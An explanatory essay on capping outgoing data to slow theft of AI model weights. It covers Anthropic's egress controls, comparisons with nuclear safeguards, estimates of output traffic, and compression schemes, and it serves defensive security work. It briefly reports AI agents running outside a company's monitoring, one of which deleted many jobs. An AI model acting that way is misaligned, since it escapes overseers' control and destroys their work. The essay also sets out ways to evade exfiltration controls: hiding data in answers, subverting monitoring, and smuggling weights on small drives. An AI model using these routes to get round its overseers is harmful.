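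The realistic danger thus depends less on the cap than on the gap between the cap and normal traffic, and on how long the company would tolerate unusual traffic. A developer can narrow the gap by setting a daily limit as well as the limit per second. The site in the example sends out 54 GB on an average day. With a daily limit of 60 GB, it could still handle short peaks at 10 Mbit/s, but a thief would have only 6 GB a day to use and would need 260 days. However, a whole day of unusually high demand, such as a product launch, would use up the allowance. Staff would then have to turn customers away or raise the limit, and a thief who can make the theft look like growing demand may get them to raise it.

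Interrupted service gives no protection against a fast theft. If the whole file can leave in 21 minutes, the thief can use the line's full capacity and accept the outage, because the weights will be gone before anyone realizes that it was not an ordinary fault. The rest of the argument works only if the cap is low enough to rule this out. A thief can also avoid interrupting service by hiding data inside the answers that customers receive, since that adds little or nothing to the traffic.

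### Anthropic's controls of May 2025

Anthropic announced its egress controls when it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These protections are for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, and applied the protections as a precaution.

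Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes its egress controls, which limit the flow of data out of its systems, as preliminary. The company regarded them as more unusual and experimental than many of its more than 100 other new measures, which followed established practice elsewhere. It expected eventually to set limits so low that a thief who had compromised much of its systems would still find it very difficult to get the weights out "before being detected". If monitoring detects unusual bandwidth use, security systems can block the traffic.

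This approach relies on detection, delay and response, with an automatic block as the first response. The draft SL5 standard instead calls for a limit that works even if nobody notices the attempted theft.

Before engineers can limit outgoing data, they have to find out what is leaving and why. Anthropic reported that this work also improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. That is plausible, because an unfamiliar transfer is much easier to spot once someone has accounted for the familiar ones. A cap can therefore improve detection before it is tight enough to add much delay. Exceptions weaken the cap, because a thief can send unlimited data through any system that staff exempt from it. Anthropic listed reducing exceptions and bypasses to its controls in general among its next steps.

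Anthropic added that it may eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside. It described the egress controls as a step toward such networks and a way to prepare for them.

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is meant to protect against theft by activist hackers, criminal and terrorist groups, corporate spies and ordinary employees, as well as broad state-sponsored attacks that do not single out the company. It excludes states that target Anthropic specifically, and about ten other groups with comparable resources. It also excludes people who have lasting access to the systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic calls them "sophisticated insiders", and they are the employees best placed to steal the weights.

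It left out the strongest attackers because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would add little to the harm they could already do. That reasoning may have been sound for Opus 4, but it gets weaker as models improve. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that by April 2026 the company considered its Mythos model capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers.

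### What changed in 2026

Two Anthropic reports from February 2026, one on the risk of sabotage by its models and the broader *Risk Report*, describe the egress controls in identical words but don't state the maximum rate at which data can leave. Nor did the 2025 ASL-3 report. Without knowing that rate, the file size and the normal level of traffic, an outsider cannot work out whether a theft would take an hour or a year.

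Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a thief who knows the limits and alarm thresholds can stay just below them. Anthropic (2026) gives a similar reason for the redactions in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of safety goals. The August 2026 risk report again listed egress limits among ten notable controls. According to the blogger's summary, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without saying which, so readers cannot tell whether the egress limits are among them.

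The clearest change is that Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, as part of a company-wide security effort that began in April. A server can then send data only to approved destinations. This does not limit how fast data can leave on an approved route, but it leaves fewer routes to measure and cap. The company also reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and expanded its monitoring of individual machines.

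Progress toward isolated networks has been less steady. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of earlier versions of the roadmap, shows that in February the company was considering a very small mock research environment to test how isolation would affect productivity. By May it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, and it postponed the first phase from mid-May to the end of September so that staff could work on more immediate improvements. In October Anthropic reported that it had built prototype environments and was running workloads in them to measure the cost, but had put little effort into corresponding physical security. It now plans to run inference systems in isolated environments in the near future, but has not said how much data they will be allowed to send out.

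Detection has also had gaps. According to the blogger's summary, from May 2025 to April 2026 Anthropic did not apply the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests to traffic from its human feedback vendors. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, and nobody noticed for eleven months. In another case, AI agents were running outside the company's monitoring on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Staff discovered them because one deleted many jobs.

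Both cases show that a company can believe it has an alarm when it does not, though neither involved outgoing bandwidth, which is much easier to measure than the intentions behind a request. Copying a file also causes no damage that would reveal the theft. By January 2027, Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for security threats, including employees and models that behave suspiciously.

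### Which attackers a delay can stop

RAND's five security levels rank defenses by the attackers they are likely to stop. Rinberg and colleagues summarize them as follows.

| Level | Attacks that a system at this level can likely stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals, with moderate effort or no specific target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
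| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions (a plausible claim rather than a likely one) |

ASL-3 is a level on Anthropic's own scale, but it covers roughly the same outside attackers as SL3. Rinberg and colleagues hope to help developers move from SL3 to SL4, and to lay some of the groundwork for SL5, by making a covert theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours.

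Anthropic said in August 2026 that neither it nor any other frontier developer could yet protect its weights against states that exploit new chains of unknown software flaws, according to a summary by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI. The company expected the task to get harder because new computing capacity comes from providers whose security varies, and because stealing the weights becomes more attractive as its models become harder to misuse or imitate through normal access. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz complained that the company's weight security was "still stuck at ASL-3".

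The strongest attackers are a particular problem for the view that a cap buys time, because they may be able to disable the alarm. A criminal group that has broken into one server has to worry about monitoring on all the others, but an intelligence service might take over the monitoring first and make it report normal traffic. The cap would still slow the theft, but the developer would be unaware of it during the extra days. To benefit from the delay, the developer needs an alarm that the attacker cannot reach from the compromised computers. The independent bit counters that Greenblatt proposed for the outgoing cable could be that alarm if someone regularly compares their totals with the amount of data customers received.

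## The view that the comparison with heavy material misleads

Critics of the comparison with heavy material start from the fact that a counter on the outgoing cable measures only what leaves by that cable. A fuel assembly weighs over half a tonne however a thief moves it, but a weights file is slow to move only over a slow connection. Critics can add that copying a file leaves the original in place, and that an intruder may not need the file at all. Few people have made this case against egress caps in particular. Much of it comes from writers who object to nuclear analogies for AI in general, and some comes from supporters of caps looking for weaknesses in their own proposal.

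### Terabytes that weigh less than a gram

A weights file can run to terabytes, but copying it is trivial for anyone with unthrottled access, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). The copy is just as easy to carry. Sandisk's 2 TB microSD card weighs 0.26 grams and could hold all of Kimi K3's published weights. A significant quantity of plutonium, 8 kg, weighs about 30,000 times as much as the card.

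Drives for data centers hold far more. Kioxia makes one that holds 245.76 TB, weighs at most 160 grams and is about the size of a large phone. It could hold 157 copies of Kimi K3. Sending that much data over a network capped at 52 GB a day would take almost 13 years. At the makers' top write speeds, writing one copy of Kimi K3 takes about three hours on the card and about seven minutes on the drive.

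In 2025, OpenAI delivered the weights of its o3 model by hand to Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the first atomic bombs. The laboratory wanted to run o3 on its Venado supercomputer, and its computers have no connection to the wider internet. Joshua Keating, who visited the laboratory in January 2026, reports in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* that an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with armed security, carrying the weights in locked metal briefcases. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that o3 was running on Venado, which had by then moved to a classified network, but did not mention how the weights had arrived.

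Guards and locks protected the weights in transit, much as they protect diamonds, because the size of the files would not have stopped anyone from carrying them off. The delivery also shows that people can carry a frontier model by hand to a computer with no outside connection. A thief with the same access could presumably carry one out the same way.

Nuclear sites can detect small amounts of plutonium and uranium at the door because both are radioactive. According to the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, doorway monitors can reliably detect "gram quantities or less" of nuclear material on people leaving. A thief who took one gram at a time to avoid them would need 8,000 trips to collect a significant quantity of plutonium. A memory card emits no such radiation, and a full card looks the same as an empty one. Guards at a data center therefore have to look for the device itself, and a metal detector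 could easily miss something that weighs a quarter of a gram.

Nuclear sites search people for firearms and explosives on the way in and for nuclear material on the way out, according to the NRC's guide to entry and exit controls. A data center has more reason to focus on the entry search and look for storage devices, because people can't copy weights onto devices they weren't able to bring inside. It must also control the thousands of drives already in the building, for example by encrypting them and destroying worn-out ones on site.

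### What forcing a thief into the building achieves

Supporters of caps can accept all this and still count the caps as a success if they force thieves to come in person. A hacker can attack from another country, try many companies at once and come back after each failure, with little risk of arrest. A thief who has to carry out a drive must first get into the building or recruit an employee. Guards and searches work against this kind of theft but not against remote hacking.

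Limits on what one person can do alone also start to matter. After the contractor Edward Snowden leaked a large number of secret files in 2013, the US National Security Agency began requiring two authorized people to approve decisions involving sensitive data. If a developer applies the same rule to its weights, a spy agency has to recruit or deceive two employees instead of one. The developer can also ban personal electronics near the servers. Some US government facilities for secret material prohibit phones, USB drives, cameras and fitness trackers in whole zones, according to AI Frontiers.

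Greenblatt made this reply when he proposed his upload limit. He regarded forcing attackers to break physical security as a big win, even though physical attacks would remain possible. He imagined thieves drilling through the walls, having staff smuggle out storage devices, or hiding a small robot in the building during construction to drill its way out later with the data.

The reply works well for criminals and ordinary hackers but less well for states. The agencies that SL5 is meant to withstand can recruit insiders at every level of a company and tamper with hardware before it reaches the data center. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study behind the five security levels, agreed with Brundage's point, telling AI Frontiers that most work in an AI laboratory does not require direct access to the full weights. The strictest rules could then apply to a small group, which would be easier to vet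 and watch than a whole company.

A developer needs both a cap on network transfers and searches for memory cards. Without the cap, a thief can send the weights out over the network and avoid the guards, and if nobody searches for memory cards, a thief can get around the cap by carrying the weights out on a cheap one. The SL5 draft deliberately moves some of the risk from network theft to physical theft by sending large transfers between sites on encrypted physical media.

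### Theft that leaves nothing missing

Nuclear operators look for theft partly by checking their stock. Over each accounting period they calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a thief takes a kilogram of plutonium, the closing stock falls by a kilogram, and the accounts show that amount as unaccounted for, within measurement error. Copying a weights file leaves the original unchanged, so the developer can count its files and compare every number in them with a reference copy without finding a discrepancy.

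The developer has to catch the copying itself or the data on its way out. Catching the copying is difficult because servers load the weights from storage whenever they start running the model, so one more reading of the file is not suspicious. An intruder in full control of a server can also alter its logs. On the outgoing cable, the developer can do a different kind of accounting:

data unaccounted for = data sent out − data that customers and staff should have received

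If 60 GB left the building on a day when its legitimate users should have received 54 GB, 6 GB are unexplained. This balance measures what passes through the exit, as a doorway monitor does, so it can detect theft even though copying leaves the stock unchanged. It misses data carried out on a drive, and a thief can keep the total at the expected level by hiding data inside legitimate answers.

Copying also makes a theft much harder to reverse. Police can weigh recovered plutonium to see whether they have all of it, but they cannot tell from a seized drive how many copies the thief made first. A thief can also sell a copy and keep the original. If each holder of Kimi K3's weights sent them to one new person over a 10 Gbit/s line, each round would take 21 minutes. Ten rounds would take about three and a half hours and turn one copy into 1,024.

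Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that reactors, fuel and centrifuges are fairly easy to notice when they cross a border, whereas very little can stop a model from spreading once its developer has released it openly. They add that people can cheaply remove a released model's safeguards by training it a little further. A thief with the weights could do the same.

A stolen model may not spread the way a released one does. A government that steals a rival's best model gains more if nobody else has it, and would probably prefer that the victim never found out. A criminal group might sell it, though, and an activist might publish it. Running the model still requires powerful hardware, so the number of people who can use it grows more slowly than the number who have the file. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*,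 argues that developers lose control once weights are public but that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

The critics are right that plutonium, unlike model weights, can't be copied, but this makes a good cap more valuable. A government that loses plutonium may still have days or months to find it before anyone can turn it into a weapon, whereas a developer whose weights are stolen may have only hours before there are copies it will never find. The developer therefore has more reason to spend money on stopping or delaying the first copy.

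### An intruder who uses the model where it is

Someone who has taken over the servers can run the model there, without the developer's monitoring. A cap on outgoing data barely hinders this, because the model's answers are much smaller than its weights. At 2 bytes per token, 1% of a 52 GB daily allowance is enough for 260 million tokens, or 2,600 short books of 100,000 tokens each. An intruder who wants a plan for a cyberattack or instructions for making a weapon needs far less.

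Greenblatt raised this objection to his own proposal. He thought unmonitored use would be considerably less bad than the loss of the weights, though it could still cause huge problems. He guessed that a developer could make it hard for an intruder to continue for long unnoticed.

There are good reasons to agree with him. An intruder who runs the model on the developer's chips needs continued access to them. Heavy use takes computing power from customers, which staff may notice. Once they find the intruder, they can cut off the connection, leaving the intruder with only the answers already received. When contractors used Anthropic's Mythos Preview without permission, the company could end their access soon after learning about it. If they had taken the weights, the company could not have stopped them from using the model this way.

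Greenblatt also considered an intruder who uses the data center to train a smaller imitation of the model, which would be quicker to send out. The training would occupy many chips for a long time, and he thought hiding it would be really hard. The intruder would also gain little compared with training a model elsewhere, unless chips were extremely scarce.

Ending an intruder's access does not undo the harm if the intruder was after the model's answers. A recipe for a pathogen is a few pages long, and an intruder who has it may never need the model again. In-place use is a limited loss for a company worried mainly about a competitor, because the competitor cannot build a business on access that may end at any moment. But if the company is worried about one catastrophic misuse, much of the danger remains despite the cap, and the company has to rely on keeping intruders off the servers and checking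 what the model is asked to do.

Guards at nuclear sites face a similar problem. Intruders who reach enough highly enriched uranium might try to set off a crude explosion on the spot, so guards at some sites have to keep them from reaching the material at all, not just stop them on the way out.

### Half a stock and half a file

Weights have one advantage over plutonium for the defender, because half a weights file is usually worth little to a thief. Every answer depends on calculations spread throughout the model, and if the second half of its layers is missing, the first half produces only intermediate numbers. A thief who wanted 8 kg of plutonium and got 4 kg would still have something valuable to sell or add to material from another source.

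The same is true of a mixture-of-experts model such as Kimi K3, although it uses only 16 of its 896 experts for each token. A thief who had a random half of the experts would have all 16 for fewer than one token in 65,000. A thief who had 90% of them would have all 16 for only about 18% of tokens. The model could still run with the experts it had, but its answers would get worse, and it needs the shared parts of the network in any case.

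This makes delay more useful for protecting weights than for protecting material that a thief can remove a little at a time. Suppose a theft proceeds at a steady rate and the defender is certain to discover it within 60 days, with each day equally likely. The table compares a thief who takes plutonium in small amounts with one who copies a model, assuming that an incomplete copy is worthless.

| Time needed to take everything | Average share of the plutonium lost | Chance of losing a working model |
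|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 87.5% | 75% |
| 30 days | 75% | 50% |
| 60 days | 50% | 0% |

Slowing the theft from 30 days to 60 reduces the average loss of plutonium by a third. The same delay prevents the loss of the model, because the thief is caught before copying the whole file. Real detection has no such firm deadline, but delay still protects the model more than the plutonium whenever a defender has a good chance of noticing before the last part of the file is out.

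The assumption that an incomplete copy is worthless overstates how well file size protects a model. A thief who can choose which parts to take will do better than one who gets a random selection. The protection therefore depends on the size of the smallest part that still works, which depends on how far a thief can compress the model. A well-equipped thief might also repair a damaged copy with further training, probably for much less than training a new model would cost.

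There is little evidence from real thefts of parts of models. In the nearest case, which AI Frontiers mentions, researchers extracted whole chunks of one of OpenAI's models just by sending it queries. The finding was serious because the extraction required no break-in, but the researchers did not get a model they could run.

### Physical and digital control in the wider dispute

These arguments are part of a larger disagreement over whether nuclear history is a useful guide to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. One difference they commonly mention is that AI is intangible software, while nuclear technology depends on physical material. Many discuss an international AI agency modeled on the IAEA, and most of these warn that changing, widely spread software would be harder for inspectors to monitor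 than uranium or plutonium.

Writers in this literature often look for something physical to control. Several of the works that Hatz reviewed propose regulating advanced chips roughly as governments regulate fissile material. But chips are not radioactive, so inspectors would find them harder to detect. Sastry and colleagues, in one of the main works on controlling chips, also warn that releasing trained weights creates a risk with no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

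AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) goes further and argues that AI has no "excludable" input, meaning one that its owner can keep from others, as governments can with plutonium. Chips come closest, but smugglers have moved them past export controls. Knowledge can be copied indefinitely, and trained models are software that companies often want to distribute widely. An official at Los Alamos made a similar point to Vox, saying that governments could tightly control supplies of uranium and plutonium, while much of AI development now happens in the open.

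These critics are mostly discussing whether governments can stop a technology from spreading worldwide. A company guarding one unreleased model has a narrower task. Its researchers may take their knowledge to a competitor, but nobody can memorize a terabyte of weights, and a rival who knows every method would still have to pay for its own training run. As long as every copy stays in buildings the company controls, it can exclude others from the weights much as it could exclude them from plutonium in a vault. Klyman and Piliero say that the nature of software will make it nearly impossible to stop finished models from spreading, and they note that many models one generation behind the frontier are free to download. But developers released those models on purpose, so their spread is little evidence of how well a company can protect weights it wants to keep private.

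The critics' point about software is sound for the file itself, which has no weight and which anyone who holds it can copy. It is weaker for the route out, since data has to leave through a cable or on a device, and a company can limit how much data passes through the cable and post guards to check for devices. Hatz argues that comparisons with nuclear policy can be useful even where the two fields differ, because it is informative to learn that a nuclear method would fail for AI. Inventories fail in this case. Exit controls carry over better, although a memory card emits no radiation that would help guards detect it.

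## How much data must leave a data center that serves a model

A developer who serves customers from a protected site cannot set the egress cap below the amount of data those customers need to receive. If the cap matches that amount exactly, the fastest possible theft takes

days = file size ÷ data sent out per day

If a site that normally sends out 0.5 TB a day were limited to that amount, a 1 TB file would take at least two days to leave. It would take somewhat less time if the developer set the limit higher to allow for busy periods. AI companies rarely publish the file size or daily output of their closed models, but some announce how many tokens they process, often when they report to investors. Those token counts are enough for a rough estimate of daily output.

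### Tokens processed by the largest services

Google and OpenAI both report the traffic through their APIs, the interfaces that other companies' software uses to send requests to a model. Google's APIs were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October 2026, or about 46 trillion a day, up from 7 billion a minute a year earlier, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). Google's chief executive put the rate at about 22 billion a minute in July (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*), so it grew by around 40% in three months.

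Google's own products add much more. eWeek's *Google I/O 2026* (2026) reports that the company was processing over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across all of them in May 2026. That is about 107 trillion a day, about four times what the APIs were handling then.

OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its APIs were processing more than 15 billion tokens a minute, or about 22 trillion a day. That excludes ChatGPT, which had over 900 million weekly users. API traffic had grown about two and a half times in a few months, from an average of about 8.6 trillion tokens a day in late 2025 (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025). OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, had just passed 1 trillion tokens a day when Aubakirova and Midha studied it. By June 2026 it was above 3 trillion, according to *3T+ token/day Coinbase of the inference economy* (Asplund, 2026).

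### From tokens processed to bytes sent out

Most of these tokens are text that customers send in, which does not leave the data center. The Chinese developer DeepSeek published separate figures for one day in February 2025, when its service took in 608 billion tokens and generated 168 billion, so output was 22% of the total. An estimate based on OpenRouter's traffic puts output at about 10%.

Estimates usually assume 2 bytes per token. This is slightly low for many models, because 2 bytes (16 bits) can distinguish only 65,536 tokens, and a vocabulary of 100,000 or more takes about 17 bits. Ordinary text characters take about 4 bytes per token. A service that displays answers while the model is still writing them may use far more, because it wraps every few characters in a separate message with its own labels. Greenblatt suggested that a developer with a tight cap on outgoing data write a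 more compact protocol, in which one message carries the next 10 tokens for each of 128 requests under a single short label.

The table uses 2 bytes per token and both estimates of the output share.

| Service | Tokens a day, in and out | All tokens in bytes | Output at 10% | Output at 22% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, June 2026 | 3 trillion | 6 TB | 0.6 TB | 1.3 TB |
| OpenAI's APIs, late 2025 | 8.6 trillion | 17 TB | 1.7 TB | 3.8 TB |
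| OpenAI's APIs, March 2026 | 22 trillion | 43 TB | 4.3 TB | 9.5 TB |
| Google's APIs, October 2026 | 46 trillion | 92 TB | 9.2 TB | 20 TB |
| All Google products, May 2026 | 107 trillion | 213 TB | 21 TB | 47 TB |

An interviewee quoted in *Output per frontier AI model* (Thompson, 2026) guessed in December 2025 that an AI company might generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens a day. Ten trillion tokens would be 20 TB, near the upper end of these estimates.

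### Output and file size at a single site

A cap on outgoing data applies to one data center, but these companies spread their traffic over many data centers and several models. DeepSeek's figures are more useful because its service ran on an average of about 227 servers with eight chips each, few enough to fit in one data center. The 168 billion tokens it generated that day come to 336 GB at 2 bytes per token. Each of its models had 671 billion parameters, or 671 GB at 8 bits per parameter. If all the answers had left through one cable capped at 336 GB per day, a thief using the cable's full capacity would have needed about two days to take one model.

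Each of those servers produced about 1.5 GB of text a day. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports a benchmark of a DeepSeek model in which each eight-chip server produced 22,300 output tokens a second, or 3.9 GB a day. Servers produce less in real use, partly because demand varies and some servers only process prompts. At these rates, it takes between about 260 and 680 servers to send out 1 TB a day. The cap of 52 GB a day, at which Kimi K3's weights would take 30 days to send out, leaves room for the output of 13 to 35 servers. It would take fewer servers to reach the cap with newer chips, and more with models that need more computation per token.

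In early 2026 Roy Rinberg, first author of the 2025 paper on inference verification, estimated that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model is also about 1 TB. An egress cap alone would then delay a thief by about a day. He started from OpenRouter's trillion tokens a day, assumed that about half were output, and guessed that OpenAI produced four times as much as OpenRouter. But he miscalculated a trillion tokens at 2 bytes each as 500 GB instead of 2 TB, and correcting this raises his estimate to about 4 TB a day. Two of his assumptions also need changing. Output is probably closer to a tenth of the total than a half, and OpenAI's APIs alone were carrying over eight times OpenRouter's traffic. With those changes the estimate falls to about 1.7 TB, so his original figure was roughly right for late 2025, in part because his errors partly cancelled out.

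A reader replied with an estimate of 1 to 10 TB of output a day for each data center, and 1 to 10 TB for the model. The output estimate started from Google's total of about a quadrillion tokens a month in July 2025. If a tenth were output, that was about 7 TB a day, or 700 GB at each of ten data centers (the number of data centers is a guess). The reader then assumed that traffic had grown 16-fold in eight months. Google's total grew only about threefold by May 2026, which would make it about 2 TB a day per data center, still within the reader's range. The reader based the model's size on Elon Musk's statements that Grok 4 has 3 trillion parameters and Grok 5 would have 6 trillion, and on Anthropic's mention of "multi-terabyte" weights.

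Across those ranges, the time needed to send out the weights runs from 2.4 hours, for a 1 TB file under a cap of 10 TB a day, to 10 days, for a 10 TB file under a cap of 1 TB a day. A file the size of Kimi K3 would take about 19 hours to leave a site that sends out 2 TB a day. None of these delays is long enough to rely on for stopping a theft without very good alarms.

Greenblatt's 2024 calculation favored the defender much more, mainly because he assumed a 100 TB file, 64 times the size of Kimi K3's. His traffic figures have proved more realistic. If a tenth of the tokens Google's APIs process are output, the APIs now generate his short book for every person on Earth in about six months, though across several models.

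The most capable models may send out much less than these totals suggest. Pichai describes Google's smaller Flash models as its workhorses, and Rijo reports that free users of the Gemini app have had only the smallest of them since October 2026. Google at first restricted its strongest model, Gemini 4 Carbon, to a group of trusted cyber defenders. If a restricted model had 100,000 users who each received 50,000 tokens a day, it would send out 10 GB a day, and a file the size of Kimi K3 would take 156 days to leave at that rate. The developer would have to cap the restricted model's outgoing data separately to get this benefit, because on a cable shared with popular models a thief could use the allowance meant for them.

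The ratio is worst for small secrets. Some companies run a public model with a private adapter, a small set of extra weights that tunes the model to their work. Rinberg estimated that an adapter is 10 to 200 MB and, after asking roughly 20 colleagues, that a team sends out about 0.7 GB a day. At that rate, a thief could take the adapter in about 20 minutes to 7 hours.

### Pictures, agents and copies of the weights

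Text is about the most compact output a model can produce. A generated picture of 1.5 MB takes as much data as 750,000 tokens. A ten-second video at 5 Mbit/s is 6.25 MB, or about 3 million tokens. A minute of speech at a modest 32 kbit/s takes 240 KB, while its roughly 200 tokens of text would take 400 bytes. A service that sent out ten million of these ten-second videos a day would need 62.5 TB, more than the highest estimate above for all of Google's text. Pichai said in July 2026 that the number of people making videos in the Gemini app each day had risen 40% since May.

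A developer can avoid sending most of this data by generating media outside the protected zone. The protected model writes a description of the picture, perhaps 200 tokens (400 bytes), and a separate image generator outside turns it into a file thousands of times larger. This works if the image generator is a different, less sensitive model, but not if the same weights produce both text and video. Some developers seem to be moving toward such combined models. Pichai describes Google's Omni as a model for creating anything from any input, starting with video. A combined model might still send out a compact internal version of the picture for an outside decoder to turn into pixels, but that would take much more data than a text description.

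Agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks, raise token totals faster than they raise outgoing traffic. Asplund attributes about seven times more inference to the shift from chatbots to agents. Much of that inference is spent rereading earlier text. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, and at each step it writes 500 tokens and gets 1,500 back from its tools. If it rereads the whole record every time, it reads about 2.5 million tokens and writes 25,000, so output is 1% of the total. In DeepSeek's figures, over half of the input was text that the service had already processed and stored.

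How much of an agent's output must leave the data center depends on where its tools run. A coding agent that works on a customer's computer has to send every command and edit to that computer. If the customer's files are on a server inside the data center, only the finished changes need to leave, but the developer then has to let customers' code run near the weights, which has its own risks.

Hidden reasoning lowers outgoing traffic in the same way. If a model writes 4,500 tokens of hidden reasoning and then a 500-token answer, only a tenth of those tokens have to leave the data center. A company that counts reasoning tokens as output will overstate how much it sends out, so the output columns in the table may be too high. Developers who show customers the full reasoning don't get this reduction.

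Copies of the weights are by far the largest single transfers. Sending Kimi K3 from one site to another takes as much data as 780 billion tokens of text, and updating ten sites takes 15.6 TB. Google sells a network that Pichai says can join a million AI chips at several data center sites into one supercomputer. A cap tight enough to protect the weights would not work on such a link. The developer has to either treat the linked sites as one protected zone, with the cap at its outer edge, or send the weights by courier, as the SL5 draft proposes.

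### Compressing text with a language model's predictions

A developer can also send the same answers in fewer bits with the help of a small model that runs on both sides of the boundary, as Greenblatt proposed. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, spends few bits on tokens that the small model can predict easily, and language models are very good at predicting text. It works like this:

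1. Both sides start with the interval from 0 to 1. The small model predicts the first token of the answer, and each possible token gets a slice as wide as its probability. If the customer asked for the capital of France, "Paris" might have a probability of 0.9 and get the slice from 0 to 0.9.
2. The sender keeps the slice for the token that the protected model actually wrote, and divides it again using the small model's predictions for the second token. If that token is a full stop with a probability of 0.5, the remaining slice might run from 0 to 0.45.
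3. After the last token, the sender transmits a short binary fraction that lies inside the final slice.
4. The receiver runs the same small model, checks which slice the fraction falls into at each step, and so recovers every token in order.

Encoding a token to which the small model gave probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. "Paris" takes 0.15 bits, the full stop takes 1 bit, and a token with a probability of one in a thousand takes about 10. A token can take up less than one bit because the sender encodes the whole message as a single number.

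Compressing answers with a language model helps the defender much more than the thief. A model trained on text can barely predict the numbers in a weights file, so the coder would make them no smaller and might make them larger. As the answers shrink, the developer can lower the cap on outgoing data, and the thief has to get the same file out under the lower cap. The thief can compress the weights with other methods, but those don't depend on how the answers are sent.

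Fabien Roger ran the early test in Greenblatt's post that got below 1 bit per token. He used smaller models from Pythia, a family of small open models, to predict the answers of larger ones. Bigger pairs of models did better. The test was easy, though, because the large model always chose its most likely token, which removes the randomness in ordinary answers. To get closer to 0.1 bits per token, Greenblatt and Roger suggested training the large model to write answers that the small one can predict more easily.

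### Measured savings and what they buy

In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on real conversations between people and chatbots. They used Mistral 7B, a small open model from 2023, as the compressor. On its own, the model reduced the text to 0.18 of its size, a compression factor of about 5.6. The ordinary compression program gzip compressed it by a factor of only 1.3 on the same measure, because text stored as tokens is already compact.

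Rinberg and colleagues then trained ten adapters for Mistral 7B, each on conversations about one subject, such as code or business. With the right adapter, the text compressed by a factor of about 11, to around 1.4 bits per token. Compression improved most for code, from a factor of 3.6 to 10. In a real service nobody labels the subject in advance, so they had a program choose the adapter from the customer's prompt, which both sides already have. The program picked the right adapter only 55% of the time but still achieved a factor of 10, because even an adapter for the wrong subject helps.

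Shortening the answers reduces the data further. Rinberg and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's large model at the time, to solve competition math problems and then rewrite each solution as briefly as possible. The rewrites were about four times shorter, but the net saving was only about twofold because the model had cut stock phrases, which are easy to predict and take almost no data to send. The compressed rewrites were 0.034 to 0.039 times the size of the original solutions, which the paper rounds to about 0.03.

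The next table applies these results to Rinberg's round numbers, and to a file the size of Kimi K3 at a site that sends out 2 TB a day before compression.

| How the developer sends answers | Compression factor | 1 TB a day becomes | Time to take 1 TB | Time to take Kimi K3 at the 2 TB site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 1 | 1 TB | 1 day | 19 hours |
| Small model alone | 5.6 | 180 GB | 5.6 days | 4.3 days |
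| Small model with adapters | 11 | 90 GB | 11 days | 8.7 days |
| Brief rewrites | 33 | 30 GB | 33 days | 26 days |

The last row is the least certain. Solutions to math problems are more predictable than conversation, and nobody has shown that a brief rewrite of ordinary advice or a short story would satisfy the customer. Rinberg and colleagues found that choosing the most compressible answer did not reduce accuracy much, but they did not measure clarity or how well the answer taught the reader. They also did not combine rewriting with adapters, which might compress better than either alone. The best of these results is about 0.5 bits per token, five times Greenblatt's target of 0.1.

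Reliability is a more immediate problem than the compression factor. The two copies of the small model have to produce exactly the same probabilities, but rounding differs slightly between chips, and even on the same chip when requests are grouped differently. After one mismatch, the receiver picks the wrong slice and decodes everything that follows as nonsense. Rinberg and colleagues restart the code at regular intervals so that an error spoils one block instead of the whole answer, but they regard the problem as unsolved. A company with millions of customers would have to solve it before lowering its cap.

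### Answers in ten bits

The most extreme method in the paper resembles the game Twenty Questions. A small model outside the zone drafts an answer and writes ten yes-or-no questions about its own work, such as whether it has set up an equation correctly. The large model answers them, and the small one revises its draft. A copy of the small model inside the zone can produce the same draft and questions, so only the ten answers have to leave the zone, at one bit each. Sending the large model's full answer would take roughly 270 to 1,700 times as much data.

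Rinberg and colleagues tried this with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the small model and Opus 4.5 as the large one. Among problems that Opus got right and Haiku initially got wrong, the ten questions let Haiku solve 23% to 72% on the easier tests and 7% to 38% on the harder ones. If the data center could send every answer this way, 1 TB of text a day would shrink to between 0.6 and 3.7 GB, and a 1 TB file would take from nine months to more than four years to leave.

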